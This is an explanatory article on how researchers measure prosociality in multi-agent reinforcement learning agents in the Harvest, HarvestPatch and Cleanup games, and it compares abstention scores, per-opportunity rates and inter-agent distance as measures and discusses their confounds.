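# Measuring prosociality in learned agents by their behaviour: restraint in using shared resources and contribution to public goods

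## Which games are used, and what could it mean for an agent in them to be prosocial?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn at the same time in a shared environment, each from the consequences of its own actions. Researchers in this field often want to know whether a program they have trained is prosocial, meaning roughly that it tends to benefit others even when this leaves it worse off. They usually can't directly read a program's goals, so they watch what it does in small simulated worlds where helping others looks different from acting selfishly. The usual evidence is restraint in harvesting a resource that the whole group depends on, or work on something that benefits the whole group.

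In a typical case, a simulated agent collects apples, each worth one point. It comes to a patch with one apple left, and if it eats that apple, nothing will grow there again. It leaves the apple and goes to another patch. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of behaviour to estimate the agent's prosociality. Whether that is sound depends on the rules of the game and on what "prosocial" means.

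A reinforcement learning agent starts out behaving more or less randomly. At each time step it gets an observation, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward, a number that the designers have attached to certain events. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The policy is a rule, stored in a neural network, that gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. Training runs for many episodes, each one a round of the game with a fixed length, usually 1,000 steps. After each episode the world resets and only the policies carry over. Agents in these games see only the part of the map around them, and each learns from its own reward alone unless the designers add something.

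### Harvest, HarvestPatch and Cleanup

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built the first version of the apple game and called it the commons game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed its parameters, renamed it Harvest and published it with a companion game, Cleanup. Much of the later work uses both games, and recent software tends to call Harvest "Commons Harvest".

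In Harvest five agents move about a grid and eat apples for one point each. An emptied cell can grow a new apple, but the chance per step depends on how many uneaten apples stand within two grid moves of it. With none nearby the chance is zero. The mean wait for a new apple is one divided by that chance, as long as the neighbours stay where they are. The 2017 game used other numbers:

| Uneaten apples nearby | Harvest (2018): chance per step | Mean wait | Commons game (2017): chance per step | Mean wait |
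|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.1 | 10 steps |

In Harvest, a cell with three neighbouring apples refills about fifty times in an episode if someone keeps picking it and the neighbours survive, while a cell with one neighbour refills about five times. The apples start in regions linked by a few cells, so a group that wants to keep eating has to harvest the dense parts and leave the linking cells unpicked. Counts of "overharvesting" are hard to compare between versions because, as the table shows, going from three neighbours to two lengthens the wait from 20 steps to 50 under one set of rules and from 20 to 100 under the other.

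HarvestPatch, by McKee and colleagues, rearranges the apples of Harvest into separate patches on a grid of 24 by 26 cells. The regrowth radius is 3, and every apple lies within that radius of all the others in its patch and of none outside it, so each patch regrows independently. A patch can refill as long as one apple remains. If an agent eats the last one, which McKee and colleagues call an endangered apple, the patch stays bare until the episode ends, so experimenters can count the bites that destroy a patch. This is harder in Harvest, where apples can grow back into an emptied spot from neighbouring areas and there is no clear point at which thinning a region becomes destroying it.

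If all five players leave endangered apples alone, the group can keep harvesting indefinitely. An agent that eats one is certain to get a point immediately, but an agent that spares it benefits only after regrowth, and only if everyone else spares it too.

In Cleanup, agents collect apples in an orchard and clean waste from a river elsewhere on the map. Under Hughes and colleagues' rules, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at every step until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. (The supplement gives the growth probability as 0.125x for a river of saturation x, which would make apples grow faster as waste increased. In the main text, growth falls linearly with waste, and the game makes sense only under that rule.) Every episode starts with waste at 40%, so no agent earns anything until one of them cleans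 the river.

To clean, an agent has to leave the orchard and fire a cleaning beam at the river. The beam has a short range in the 25-by-18 grid that McKee and colleagues use. Waste returns at about one cell every two steps, so a single visit has little lasting effect. Firing the beam doesn't lower the agent's score, but while the agent is away, those who stayed in the orchard eat apples it could have eaten.

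In both games, an agent can fire a second beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. The 2017 commons game instead has a time-out beam, which removes the target for 25 steps and takes no points from anyone.

Games with the same name also differ between papers. In the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each use of the cleaning beam loses the agent a point, in addition to the apples it misses while cleaning. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which puts agents built on large language models into both games, divides the waste into 15 types and leaves the agents to discover which pairs of tools remove which types. Cleaning a cell therefore involves a different sacrifice in each version, which makes raw counts of cleaned cells hard to compare.

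### Why these games are social dilemmas

The apples in Harvest are a common-pool resource, like fisheries and groundwater basins, because it is hard to keep others from using them and each use leaves less for everyone else. The clean river in Cleanup is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. An agent that stays in the orchard while others clean is free-riding. The apples in Cleanup still go to whoever picks them first, but all agents share the growth rate. Hughes and colleagues point out that Harvest calls for passive abstention and Cleanup for active provision. This matters for measurement because an agent can fail to eat an apple for many reasons, including never having noticed it, but it can hardly clean a river by accident.

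Economists study public goods in a much barer form. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, describe the typical experiment: four participants each decide how many points to put into a common project, and each then receives a fraction of the total. In the standard linear version, player *i* starts with an endowment *e*, contributes *c<sub>i</sub>* and ends with

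$$\pi_i = e - c_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j, \qquad \frac{1}{n} < a < 1 .$$

The number *a* is what each player gets back for every point that anyone contributes. Because *a* is below 1, a player who contributes a point gets back less than a point from it. Because *a* is above 1/*n*, the group as a whole gets back more than a point. Suppose four players have 20 points each and *a* = 0.4. Each ends with 32 if all give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 44, and a player who is the only one to give everything while the others keep theirs ends with 8.

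This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each member gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. A Schelling diagram shows the payoffs in such a game for any number of players. The horizontal axis shows ℓ, the number of other players who cooperate. One curve, *R<sub>c</sub>*(ℓ+1), gives the payoff of one more player if it cooperates, and the other, *R<sub>d</sub>*(ℓ), gives its payoff if it defects. In the example the curves are the straight lines 8(ℓ+1) and 20 + 8ℓ. A player gets 12 points more by defecting at every value of ℓ, but each player gets 32 if everyone cooperates (the right end of the cooperators' line) and only 20 if everyone defects (the left end of the defectors' line).

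Hughes and colleagues use three conditions to decide whether a game with *N* players qualifies:

1. Everyone cooperating pays better than everyone defecting: *R<sub>c</sub>*(*N*) > *R<sub>d</sub>*(0).
2. Everyone cooperating pays a cooperator better than cooperating among defectors.
3. Defecting pays better than cooperating when few others cooperate (they call this fear), or when many others do (greed), or in both cases.

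The numerical example shows both fear and greed. Harvest and Cleanup are also *intertemporal* dilemmas, because defecting is the best choice over a short enough horizon and the damage comes later.

The diagram is hard to draw for a grid game because no single action counts as cooperating. Hughes and colleagues therefore altered the environment to fix which agents cooperated. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas and counted those agents as cooperators. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward to encourage cleaning. Both games then met the conditions. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) run the same kind of check on *SocialJax*, their set of fast reimplementations of such games.

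Some games with actions labelled "prosocial" are not social dilemmas. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) contains diagrams for Commons Harvest, Clean Up and a mushroom-picking game in which some mushrooms are labelled "prosocial". The first two games are dilemmas. In the mushroom game, total reward was highest when one player defected, and gathering the prosocial mushrooms was the best policy even for a purely self-interested agent. Gathering them is therefore not evidence that an agent is prosocial.

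Passing the check also has a limited meaning. The diagram compares whole policies, averaged over whole episodes, and the experimenter chooses which policies represent cooperation. A game can therefore satisfy all three conditions and still contain many moments when an agent would get more reward in the long run by sparing an apple than by eating it.

### What the group measures describe

Ordinary reinforcement learning has an obvious yardstick, the reward an agent collects. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number does this job when incentives conflict, and they introduced several measures to summarise what a group of *N* agents does over an episode of *T* steps. Write *R<sup>i</sup>* for the total reward of agent *i*. Then collective return (*U*), equality (*E*) and sustainability (*S*) are

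$$U = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R^i - R^j|}{N\sum_{k} R^k}, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right],$$

where *t<sup>i</sup>* is the average time step at which agent *i* receives its rewards, and the upper sum in *E* takes each pair of agents once. Collective return, which Perolat and colleagues also call efficiency, is everything the group earned per step. Equality subtracts the Gini coefficient, the usual statistic of income inequality, from 1. For five agents with no negative totals it runs from 0.2, when one agent takes everything, up to 1. Sustainability is a kind of centre of gravity in time. A group that picks apples steadily through 1,000 steps scores around 500, and one that strips the orchard evenly over the first 200 steps and then starves scores around 100.

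All three are sums or averages over all the agents, so they can be good even when no agent behaves well. In an experiment by Perolat and colleagues, agents first learned to harvest so fast that the apples ran out, and sustainability collapsed. It later recovered because the agents learned to hit one another with the time-out beam, not because they learned restraint. The beam kept enough of them off the field at any moment for the apples to regrow. When the experimenters disabled it, the orchard did much worse.

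Equality misleads in a different way. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch, some purely on their own reward and some with an added reward term that favoured income for others over income for themselves. The selfish populations reached an equality of 0.90, while the altruistic ones reached only 0.29 because a few agents collected most of the apples while the rest held back. But the altruistic populations' collective return was more than two and a half times as high (1,553 against 588). Both measures describe a whole population, so neither figure can be assigned to a particular agent.

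Measuring an individual's prosociality requires a separate record of each agent's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues add a fourth quantity for Cleanup, the number of waste cells that the group removes, and this one can be divided into a number for each agent. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues count cleaned water tiles for Clean Up, and each tile can be credited to the agent that cleaned it. For Commons Harvest they count the apples still on the map, which can't be credited to any particular agent's restraint. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, with most measures either specific to one task or subjective.

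### Three senses of "prosocial"

Even when we know that a particular agent left a particular apple unpicked, the claim that it acted prosocially can mean at least three things.

Calling an agent *prosocial in effect* means that its behaviour benefited others, whatever produced that behaviour. An agent that spares an endangered apple in a patch where others feed is prosocial in this sense. If it is the only agent that ever visits the patch, and it later returns to eat the regrowth, sparing the apple benefits no one else.

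Calling behaviour prosocial can mean that it benefited others at the agent's expense, a sense we can call *prosocial at a cost*. Everett and colleagues' definition, actions that benefit others "often at some immediate cost to oneself", sits between this sense and the weaker one. An agent that leaves an apple always gives up one point immediately. Whether there is a cost in the end depends on a comparison with the self-interested baseline, which is what a competent agent that cared only about its own reward would have done in the same place. The score does not include this comparison. If the self-interested agent would also have left the apple, in order to eat more apples later, the restraint had no cost in the end.

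It can also mean that the behaviour came from caring about how others fare, which makes the agent *prosocial in motive*. Du and colleagues note that "altruism" in this literature means caring about the wellbeing of others and does not require self-sacrifice, so an agent may care about others without losing anything. An agent may also give up some of its own reward in a way that helps others for reasons unrelated to them, for instance because it learned badly.

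In work on people, Everett and colleagues separate preferences, what a person wants to happen, from beliefs, what the person expects others to do. Someone who contributes to a public good or takes little from a common pool may want the others to do well, or may expect them to reciprocate. Some laboratory games rule out the second explanation by design. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result, so a gift is fairly direct evidence of a preference. Harvest and Cleanup leave both explanations open, because the agents meet for 1,000 steps, can observe one another, and can fine one another 50 points. An agent that leaves the last apple alone may have learned that eating last apples gets it fined.

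A second obstacle is that a learned agent in a grid world has no obvious selfish strategy. Everett and colleagues explain why economists think they can infer a motive from a move. In the typical economic game, the selfish strategy is strictly better for a self-interested player and obvious to anyone, so a person who does not play it must have wanted something else. A learned agent has to discover a selfish strategy by trial and error, with rewards that arrive hundreds of steps after the actions that caused them. It may never do so, so its failure to be selfish is weak evidence that it had another aim.

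It is hard to say what a motive would be in such an agent. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, concede that their simple agents have no internal variables that correspond directly to the trust or concern for others that social psychologists use to explain human cooperation. A disposition is a more workable notion. A prosocial disposition is a stable tendency, across situations, to benefit others, even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. We can attribute one to an agent without settling whether it cares about anything in a richer sense, and we can test for it by checking whether the agent goes on helping when the map changes, when its companions change, and when helping no longer earns it reward. This is also what most people want to know when they ask about prosociality, because they want to predict what the agent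 will do elsewhere.

### From single actions to policies and proxies

One spared apple does not show that an agent tends towards restraint. Leibo and colleagues wrote that "Cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions." Eating an apple is harmless in a full patch but ruinous in a nearly empty one, and an agent may fire a beam once by accident, so cooperativeness has to be judged over many steps. Leibo and colleagues add that it is a matter of degree, so sorting policies into cooperators and defectors requires a continuous measure with chosen cutoffs.

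They pick a *social behaviour metric* α that gives each policy a number, and two thresholds. If α measures aggressiveness, a policy π counts as cooperating when α(π) < α<sub>c</sub> and as defecting when α(π) > α<sub>d</sub>. Policies in between belong to neither group. They apply this to Gathering, a two-player game in which apples regrow at a fixed rate and a player hit twice by a beam leaves the game for a while. The metric is how often an agent fires its beam, relative to the time that both players are present. Agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for long, and seldom where apples were plentiful. They then took policies from the plentiful conditions as cooperators and policies from the scarce conditions as defectors, and matched them against each other to work out the payoffs. In most of the settings that were social dilemmas, the payoffs were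 those of a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

All of those agents were selfish, in that each learned only from its own reward. The cooperators had trained where resources were plentiful, and the defectors where they were scarce. The metric classifies policies by their effects on others, which is all that the payoff analysis requires. It could not have classified them by motive, because the agents' motives did not differ.

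Leibo and colleagues call the rate of beam use a proxy for the tendency to defect, meaning something observable that is measured in place of something that can't be observed directly. McKee and colleagues also rely on proxies when they write that an agent's prosociality "can be estimated" from its abstention from endangered apples, which they turn into a score for each episode, and from the amount of pollution it cleans. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. The same measure can be valid for one concept and not for another. Beam use in Gathering is a plausible measure of aggressive conduct but not of ill will. Each endangered apple in HarvestPatch keeps a patch alive, so sparing them is a reasonable measure of behaviour that is prosocial in effect. Treating it as a sign of a prosocial disposition requires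 further evidence: that a competent selfish agent would have behaved otherwise, that the score rises when concern for others is built into an agent, and that an agent with a high score in HarvestPatch also does its share of cleaning the river.

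## How is abstention from over-harvesting scored?

McKee and colleagues estimate restraint in HarvestPatch with an abstention score, a single number for each agent in each episode. The score depends on how many endangered apples the agent ate and when.

The score covers only endangered apples because a patch can recover after any other apple is eaten. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the Melting Pot suite of test scenarios for multi-agent learning, a lone agent has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch except near the end of the episode. When other agents are present, it does have an incentive, because one of them may take the apple first. In the Schelling diagrams for *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues found that agents trained only on their own reward typically ate the last apple in a patch, and that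 in the open version of the game one such agent was enough to cut the others' returns severely.

### A formula for the score

McKee and colleagues describe the score in words, without a formula. It combines the number of endangered apples an agent ate with a normalisation factor for when it ate them. An agent scores 1 if it ate no endangered apples, or ate them only on the final step. It would score 0 if it ate one from every patch on the first step, but this is impossible because an agent cannot be in every patch at once.

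The simplest formula that meets these conditions is the following. It is a reconstruction, and McKee and colleagues may have calculated the score differently:

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{T-t_k}{T-1}$$

Here *P* is the number of patches, *T* the number of steps in the episode, *n* the number of endangered apples the agent ate, and *t<sub>k</sub>* the step at which it ate the *k*th. Each of these apples has a weight that falls steadily from 1 if eaten on the first step to 0 if eaten on the last. The formula equals 1 minus (*n*/*P*) times the average weight, which separates how many apples the agent ate from when it ate them.

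Suppose there are 10 patches and 1,000 steps, and an agent eats endangered apples at steps 200 and 700. The weights are 800/999 = 0.80 and 300/999 = 0.30. They add up to 1.10, and dividing by the 10 patches gives 0.11, so the score is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

It makes sense to weight early bites more heavily, because a patch that dies at step 200 would otherwise have fed the group for another 800 steps. The weight estimates this lost harvest, but only roughly, because a patch with a single apple regrows slowly at first. It also treats all patches alike, which would matter in a map like the Commons Harvest one in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, which has four large patches and two small ones.

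Fixing the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 does not determine the scores in between. Squaring each weight would leave both ends unchanged but raise the example agent's score from 0.89 to 0.93. So it is safer to compare agents scored with the same formula than to read much into a single score.

The scores also cluster near the top. A patch can die only once in an episode, so the five agents' total loss is at most 1, and their scores average at least 0.8 however badly the group behaves. If a group strips all ten patches around step 200, with each agent finishing off two, every member scores about 0.84. If one agent finishes off all ten around the same step, it scores about 0.20 and its companions score 1. A greedy agent therefore scores higher when its companions are also greedy, because they take some of the endangered apples first.

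### Scoring restraint per opportunity

The abstention score doesn't count the endangered apples that an agent leaves uneaten, so agents that showed different amounts of restraint can get the same score. For example, two agents that each ate two endangered apples, at steps 200 and 700, would both score 0.89 even if one came across only those two and the other came across twenty and spared 18. Twenty encounters are possible with ten patches because a spared patch can regrow and run down to one apple again.

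A rate per opportunity, the number of endangered apples eaten divided by the number encountered, does separate the agents, at 1 for agent A and 0.1 for agent B. To calculate it, the experimenter has to log every encounter, which is easy in a simulator, and define what counts as one, which is harder.

The loosest rule would count an encounter whenever an endangered apple is in the agent's field of view, a window of 15 by 15 cells that extends seven cells from the agent in each direction. But other apples in the patch could lie up to three cells beyond the one the agent sees, so if that apple is near the edge of the window, the agent can't tell whether it is the last. A stricter rule would count an encounter only when the apple is within four cells of the agent both horizontally and vertically, since then the agent can see the whole patch.

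The rule also has to define when an encounter ends, or an agent that waits beside an apple for 50 steps will get credit for 50 acts of restraint. An encounter could end when the agent eats the apple, the agent moves out of range, or the patch regrows. If another agent eats the apple first, the encounter should probably be left out, because the agent being scored may have been on its way to eat it.

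Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, used a measure of this kind for language-model agents in Commons Harvest. They counted how often an agent moved closer to the last apple of a tree (their word for a patch) and divided by how often such an apple was the nearest one to the agent. They point out that the nearest apple may lie outside the agent's view, in which case the agent had no decision to make. The numerator also includes moves that bring an agent closer to the apple on its way somewhere else. The ratio was similar whether the prompt told the agents to be cooperative, told them to be selfish or gave them no personality. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the agents poorly understood the consequences of their actions, but a measure this noisy could also have hidden a real difference between the prompts.

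An abstention rate based on only two encounters is weak evidence, so encounters need to be pooled over many episodes. McKee and colleagues ran 100 evaluation episodes, each with five agents drawn at random from a population of 30. That gives about 17 episodes per agent, which might be enough. The plain rate ignores timing, so it treats eating an apple at step 990 the same as eating one at step 10 unless the experimenter adds weights. Agents also partly create their own opportunities to abstain. An agent that eats a patch down to a single apple and then walks away earns credit for sparing it, while one that leaves when three apples remain earns nothing, although it has done less damage.

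### Agents that look more restrained than they are

An agent that stands still for a whole episode has an abstention score of 1, as does one that has learned nothing or is stuck in a corner. Agents that move at random can also leave the stock healthy. In the altruistic populations that McKee and colleagues trained, a few agents collected most of the reward. The others may also have high abstention scores, because an agent that has mostly given up harvesting will rarely eat an endangered apple.

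Guo and colleagues found the same problem with a group measure, the number of apples left on the map. In the open version of Commons Harvest, agents that learned from a shared reward left about 24 apples and earned a return of about 420. Agents trained to prefer that reward go to others left about 38 apples but earned only about 255. They explain that such agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, and that in extreme cases nobody collects any and the measure stays high.

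A rate per opportunity gives no score to an agent that never goes near an apple, because it has no encounters to count. But an idle agent that happens to be standing next to the last apple of a patch would still be credited with restraint. We could instead take how often an agent eats an adjacent apple in a full patch and subtract how often it eats one that is the last in its patch. The difference is close to 0 for an idle agent, which never eats either, and for a greedy one, which nearly always eats both. It is close to 1 only for an agent that harvests freely and spares last apples.

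The opposite error is also possible. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes Harvest as having no separate action for eating, so an agent collects an apple by stepping onto its tile. If HarvestPatch works the same way, an agent that crosses a patch on its way elsewhere may eat the last apple without meaning to, and an agent that wants to spare it has to walk around it.

The score also penalizes only the agent that eats a patch's last apple. Suppose a patch has eight apples. One agent eats seven and leaves, and another arrives at step 200 and eats the eighth. With ten patches, the agent that ate seven scores 1 and the agent that ate one scores 0.92. This is defensible if we only want to know which agent irreversibly destroyed the patch, since it could still have recovered after the seventh apple was eaten. But as an estimate of how much each agent cares about the others, the score ranks the two in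 the wrong order or, at best, gives little information about either.

Agents can also look restrained because others keep them away from the apples. In one experiment by Perolat and colleagues, only one of twelve agents could use the time-out beam. That agent took over a territory, drove the others off and harvested sustainably inside it. The others wandered over more of the map and collected less. If we scored those eleven on whether they left the last apples in that territory, they would do very well, even though they hardly had a chance to eat any. HarvestPatch uses fines instead of the commons game's time-outs, but an agent that stays out of a patch because it expects to lose 50 points there would get the same score.

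### When no single apple is decisive

In the original Harvest, with its linked regions, there is usually no last apple to watch, and each bite does a different amount of damage depending on what is left around it. When an agent eats an apple, every empty cell within two moves loses a neighbour. The regrowth rules of each version determine how much that lowers the cell's chance of growing a new apple:

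| Apples near an empty cell, before and after the bite | Harvest (2018): drop in chance per step | Commons game (2017) | Melting Pot's Commons Harvest (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In Harvest, going from three neighbouring apples to two lowers the chance of regrowth six times as much as losing the last neighbour does. Losing the last neighbour matters because the loss is permanent, but by then regrowth has already slowed to a tenth of its full rate. If HarvestPatch has similar growth rates, much of the harm there also happens before any apple is endangered. Going from two neighbours to one slows regrowth in Harvest but not in the 2017 game, so the measure has to match the version of the game.

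Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, needed a score for individual agents in Harvest and found no clear one. They settled on an approximation. For each apple *a* that an agent eats, sus(*a*) is the number of other apples within two moves, counted up to a maximum of 3, the point above which extra neighbours no longer speed up regrowth. If the agent has eaten *k* apples so far, its score is

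$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,k-i}\,\mathrm{sus}(a_i),$$

where γ is a number below 1 that makes older bites count for less.

This score treats idleness in the opposite way to the abstention score, giving an agent that eats nothing 0, the lowest possible value. It also rises with every apple eaten that had any neighbours. With γ close to 1, an agent that eats twenty apples with one neighbour each scores higher than an agent that eats five apples with three neighbours each (about 20 against 15). This mattered less for Eccles and colleagues, who used the score as a training signal, penalising some agents whenever their score differed from that of a companion that learned only from its own reward. Dividing by the number of apples eaten would make more sense for evaluating restraint, and gives an average of about 1 for the first agent and 3 for the second.

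The training experiment is some evidence that the score tracks real damage to the stock. Groups of selfish learners ate their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway under perfectly even harvesting. Groups with agents trained to match the score harvested more sustainably and collected more in total.

Counting neighbours can still give the same value of sus(*a*) to two apples whose loss would do very different amounts of harm. An apple that links two regions may have only one neighbour, as may a stray apple at the edge of the map, whose loss hurts nobody much. An experimenter who controls the simulator could rerun the game from the moment of the bite, with and without it, and compare how much the other agents collect afterwards. This takes a lot of computation, and the result would depend on how the other agents behave in the reruns.

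Another way to score restraint without relying on a last apple is to set each agent a quota. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of language models sharing a resource, divides the amount the group can sustainably take in a round by the number of agents and records the first round in which an agent takes more than its share. In Harvest, the experimenter could calculate the sustainable amount by adding up the regrowth probabilities of all the empty cells on the map. But the agents see only part of the map, so some would exceed their share without being able to know it.

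Like the abstention score, the quota also fails to distinguish groups that kept cooperating from groups whose resource collapsed before the agent had a chance to take too much. The paper's table lists "None" in both cases, because the agent never exceeded its share.

### Why group sustainability can't replace an individual score

The sustainability measure from the commons game takes the average time at which each agent receives its rewards, then averages these times across agents. An agent's own average time is a poor score for its restraint, because it depends mostly on what the others do. A greedy agent among four restrained ones finds apples throughout the episode, so its average may be close to 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps. A restrained agent among four greedy ones has nothing left to eat after step 200 or so, and its average is about 100. The greedy agent would therefore be ranked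 as more sustainable.

More recent group measures have the same limit. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues record how long the orchard lasts, as the step at which somebody eats the last apple on the map. Teams made up entirely of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it going much longer than teams of any other model. When one Claude agent played with four other models, the orchard ran out about as early as it did for teams made up of those other models. The Claude agent may have held back while the others ate what it left, or it may have stopped holding back. Guo and colleagues could tell only from the agent's own behaviour and notes that it had stopped. It had written "Apples held back mostly go to others", and it no longer left apples to regrow.

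## Does keeping away from other agents indicate prosociality?

A group can protect a patch without any agent having to spare the last apple, as long as few enough agents feed there. Several agents in one patch can strip it faster than it regrows and then move on to the next, but if they harvest in separate patches, each patch has time to refill. For this reason, McKee and colleagues also measured how far each agent in HarvestPatch stayed from the others. In the population they examined, agents trained to care more about others' reward kept farther away from other agents.

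With the regrowth probabilities in Harvest, a patch that can feed one agent for a whole episode can be emptied by two. Suppose a patch has eight cells where apples grow, all close enough to count as neighbours. Each empty cell refills with probability 0.05 per step while three or more apples remain, and with a lower probability when fewer remain. The patch regrows fastest with three apples left and five cells empty, at 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 apples per step, or one apple every four steps. An agent that eats one apple every six steps stays below that limit and can feed there all episode if it slows down whenever the stock runs low. Two such agents together eat one apple every three steps, which is more than the patch can replace at any stock level, and they empty it in about 40 steps. HarvestPatch may use different probabilities, but any patch has a maximum regrowth rate.

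### Computing the distance

McKee and colleagues give no formula for distance in their main text. The obvious candidate is an average over all steps and all co-players:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d\!\left(x_i^t, x_j^t\right)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>* is agent *i*'s cell at step *t*, *N* is the number of players, and *d* is the distance between two cells, for example the number of moves between them.

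An agent's mean distance from its companions doesn't show whether it shares a patch with one of them. Suppose agent A has one companion 2 moves away and three companions 18 moves away, while agent B has all four companions 14 moves away. Both have a mean distance of 14. But A and its nearest companion are probably eating from the same patch, which would be bare within about 40 steps under the growth rule above, while B has its patch to itself. The distance to the nearest companion is 2 for A and 14 for B, so it distinguishes the two cases.

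Nearest-neighbour distance also doesn't show whether other agents used a patch recently. An agent that enters each patch ten steps after another has left is never close to anybody, yet it eats from a stock that has had no time to recover. To measure pressure on a patch directly, an experimenter could count, for each apple an agent eats, how many other agents ate from that patch in the previous 50 steps or so.

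Raw distances also depend on the map. Two agents on random cells of an open 24-by-26 grid are about 17 moves apart on average, and this average grows with the size of the grid, so a distance of 15 could mean crowding on one map and wide spacing on another. The spacing of the patches matters too, since agents with the same habits stand closer together in neighbouring patches five cells apart than in neighbouring patches twelve cells apart.

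The agent sees seven cells in each direction, so it can react to another agent five cells away but cannot see whether one is 12 or 20 cells away. McKee and colleagues' agents have a memory, so an agent might steer away from where it last saw someone, but most of the variation in distance at long range probably comes from where the others happened to go. Measuring the share of steps that an agent spends with nobody in view would leave that variation out.

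### One agent's score and everyone else's movements

An agent can spare an apple by itself, but its distance from another agent depends on what both of them do. If four agents feed about 2 moves from one another and a fifth keeps about 20 moves away from all of them, the fifth has a mean distance of about 20. The other four each have a mean distance of about (2 + 2 + 2 + 20) / 4 = 6.5, which would fall to about 2 if the fifth joined them. Most of their score therefore comes from the fifth agent avoiding them. Likewise, an agent that tries to keep its distance gets a low score if another keeps following it.

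Random grouping helps show whether an agent keeps its distance or its companions do. McKee and colleagues drew a new group for every evaluation episode, so each agent met many different companions, and a persistent difference between two agents' average distances probably comes from the agents themselves. An experimenter could also credit an agent only with the steps on which its own move increased the distance.

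A harder problem is that an agent may keep its distance only because the others do. McKee and colleagues call spacing a "convention", meaning a habit that a group settles into and that helps it avoid collapse. Driving on the agreed side of the road is also a convention, and nobody takes it as a sign of kindness, because once others do it each driver is better off doing it too. Similarly, if the other agents have already spread out over the patches, an agent looking for food does well to find an unoccupied one. The convention can therefore be good for the group even though following it is little evidence that any one agent is prosocial. An agent's behaviour would be better evidence if its companions did not follow the convention, for instance if it kept leaving crowded patches while the others went on crowding them.

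### Selfish reasons to keep a distance

The simplest rival explanation is that the agent is avoiding competition. An agent that shares a patch loses apples to others that reach them first, so it can collect more by feeding where there are no other agents. Perolat and colleagues saw the beginnings of this in their commons game, where agents that learned only from their own reward soon learned to move towards denser apples. Patches with another agent in them tend to be less dense, so this can also lead agents away from each other.

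The link between distance and built-in concern for others is some evidence against the explanation that agents keep away to find an uncontested patch, since a selfish agent has at least as much reason to do that. But an agent that has mostly stopped eating and wanders around the edge of the map also keeps a large distance, and the altruistic populations in the same study contained many agents that earned little.

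Agents may also stay apart to avoid the beam. A hit takes 50 points from the target, while the median return in McKee and colleagues' mixed populations was only 27.8, so an agent could lose more from a single hit than a typical agent earned. Early in training, selfish agents fired so often that returns were negative. They then learned not to fire, which makes fear of the beam a weaker explanation by the end of training, at least in populations like theirs. The habit of keeping away could still have persisted, because an agent that learned early to avoid others has few chances to learn that approaching them has become safe. Training a second population with the beam disabled would show whether the beam causes agents to stay apart.

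### Holding a territory

An agent can also be far from others because it drives them off. Perolat and colleagues found a clear case of this in their commons game. They first put a single agent on a small map, where a player moving at random sometimes eats every apple and so ends its own supply. The agent learned a near-optimal route, harvesting slowly enough for the apples to regrow. With no other agents to be considerate of, it learned to do this only because restraint earned more reward.

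Perolat and colleagues then put twelve agents on a large open map and gave only one of them the time-out beam. Using the beam took some time away from harvesting, because the agent had to chase its targets and aim. They repeated the experiment with several random seeds and compared each agent's return with its range, measured as the variance of its position over the episode. The agent with the beam stayed in a smaller part of the map than the other eleven and collected more apples. It kept a healthy stock inside its territory by shutting the others out, while they depleted the rest, which was most of the map.

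Economists have a standard explanation for this. A resource that one agent can keep others from using is a private good, and its owner has a strong reason to harvest slowly because the owner alone will collect what grows back. The agent with the beam had turned part of a common-pool resource into something close to a private good.

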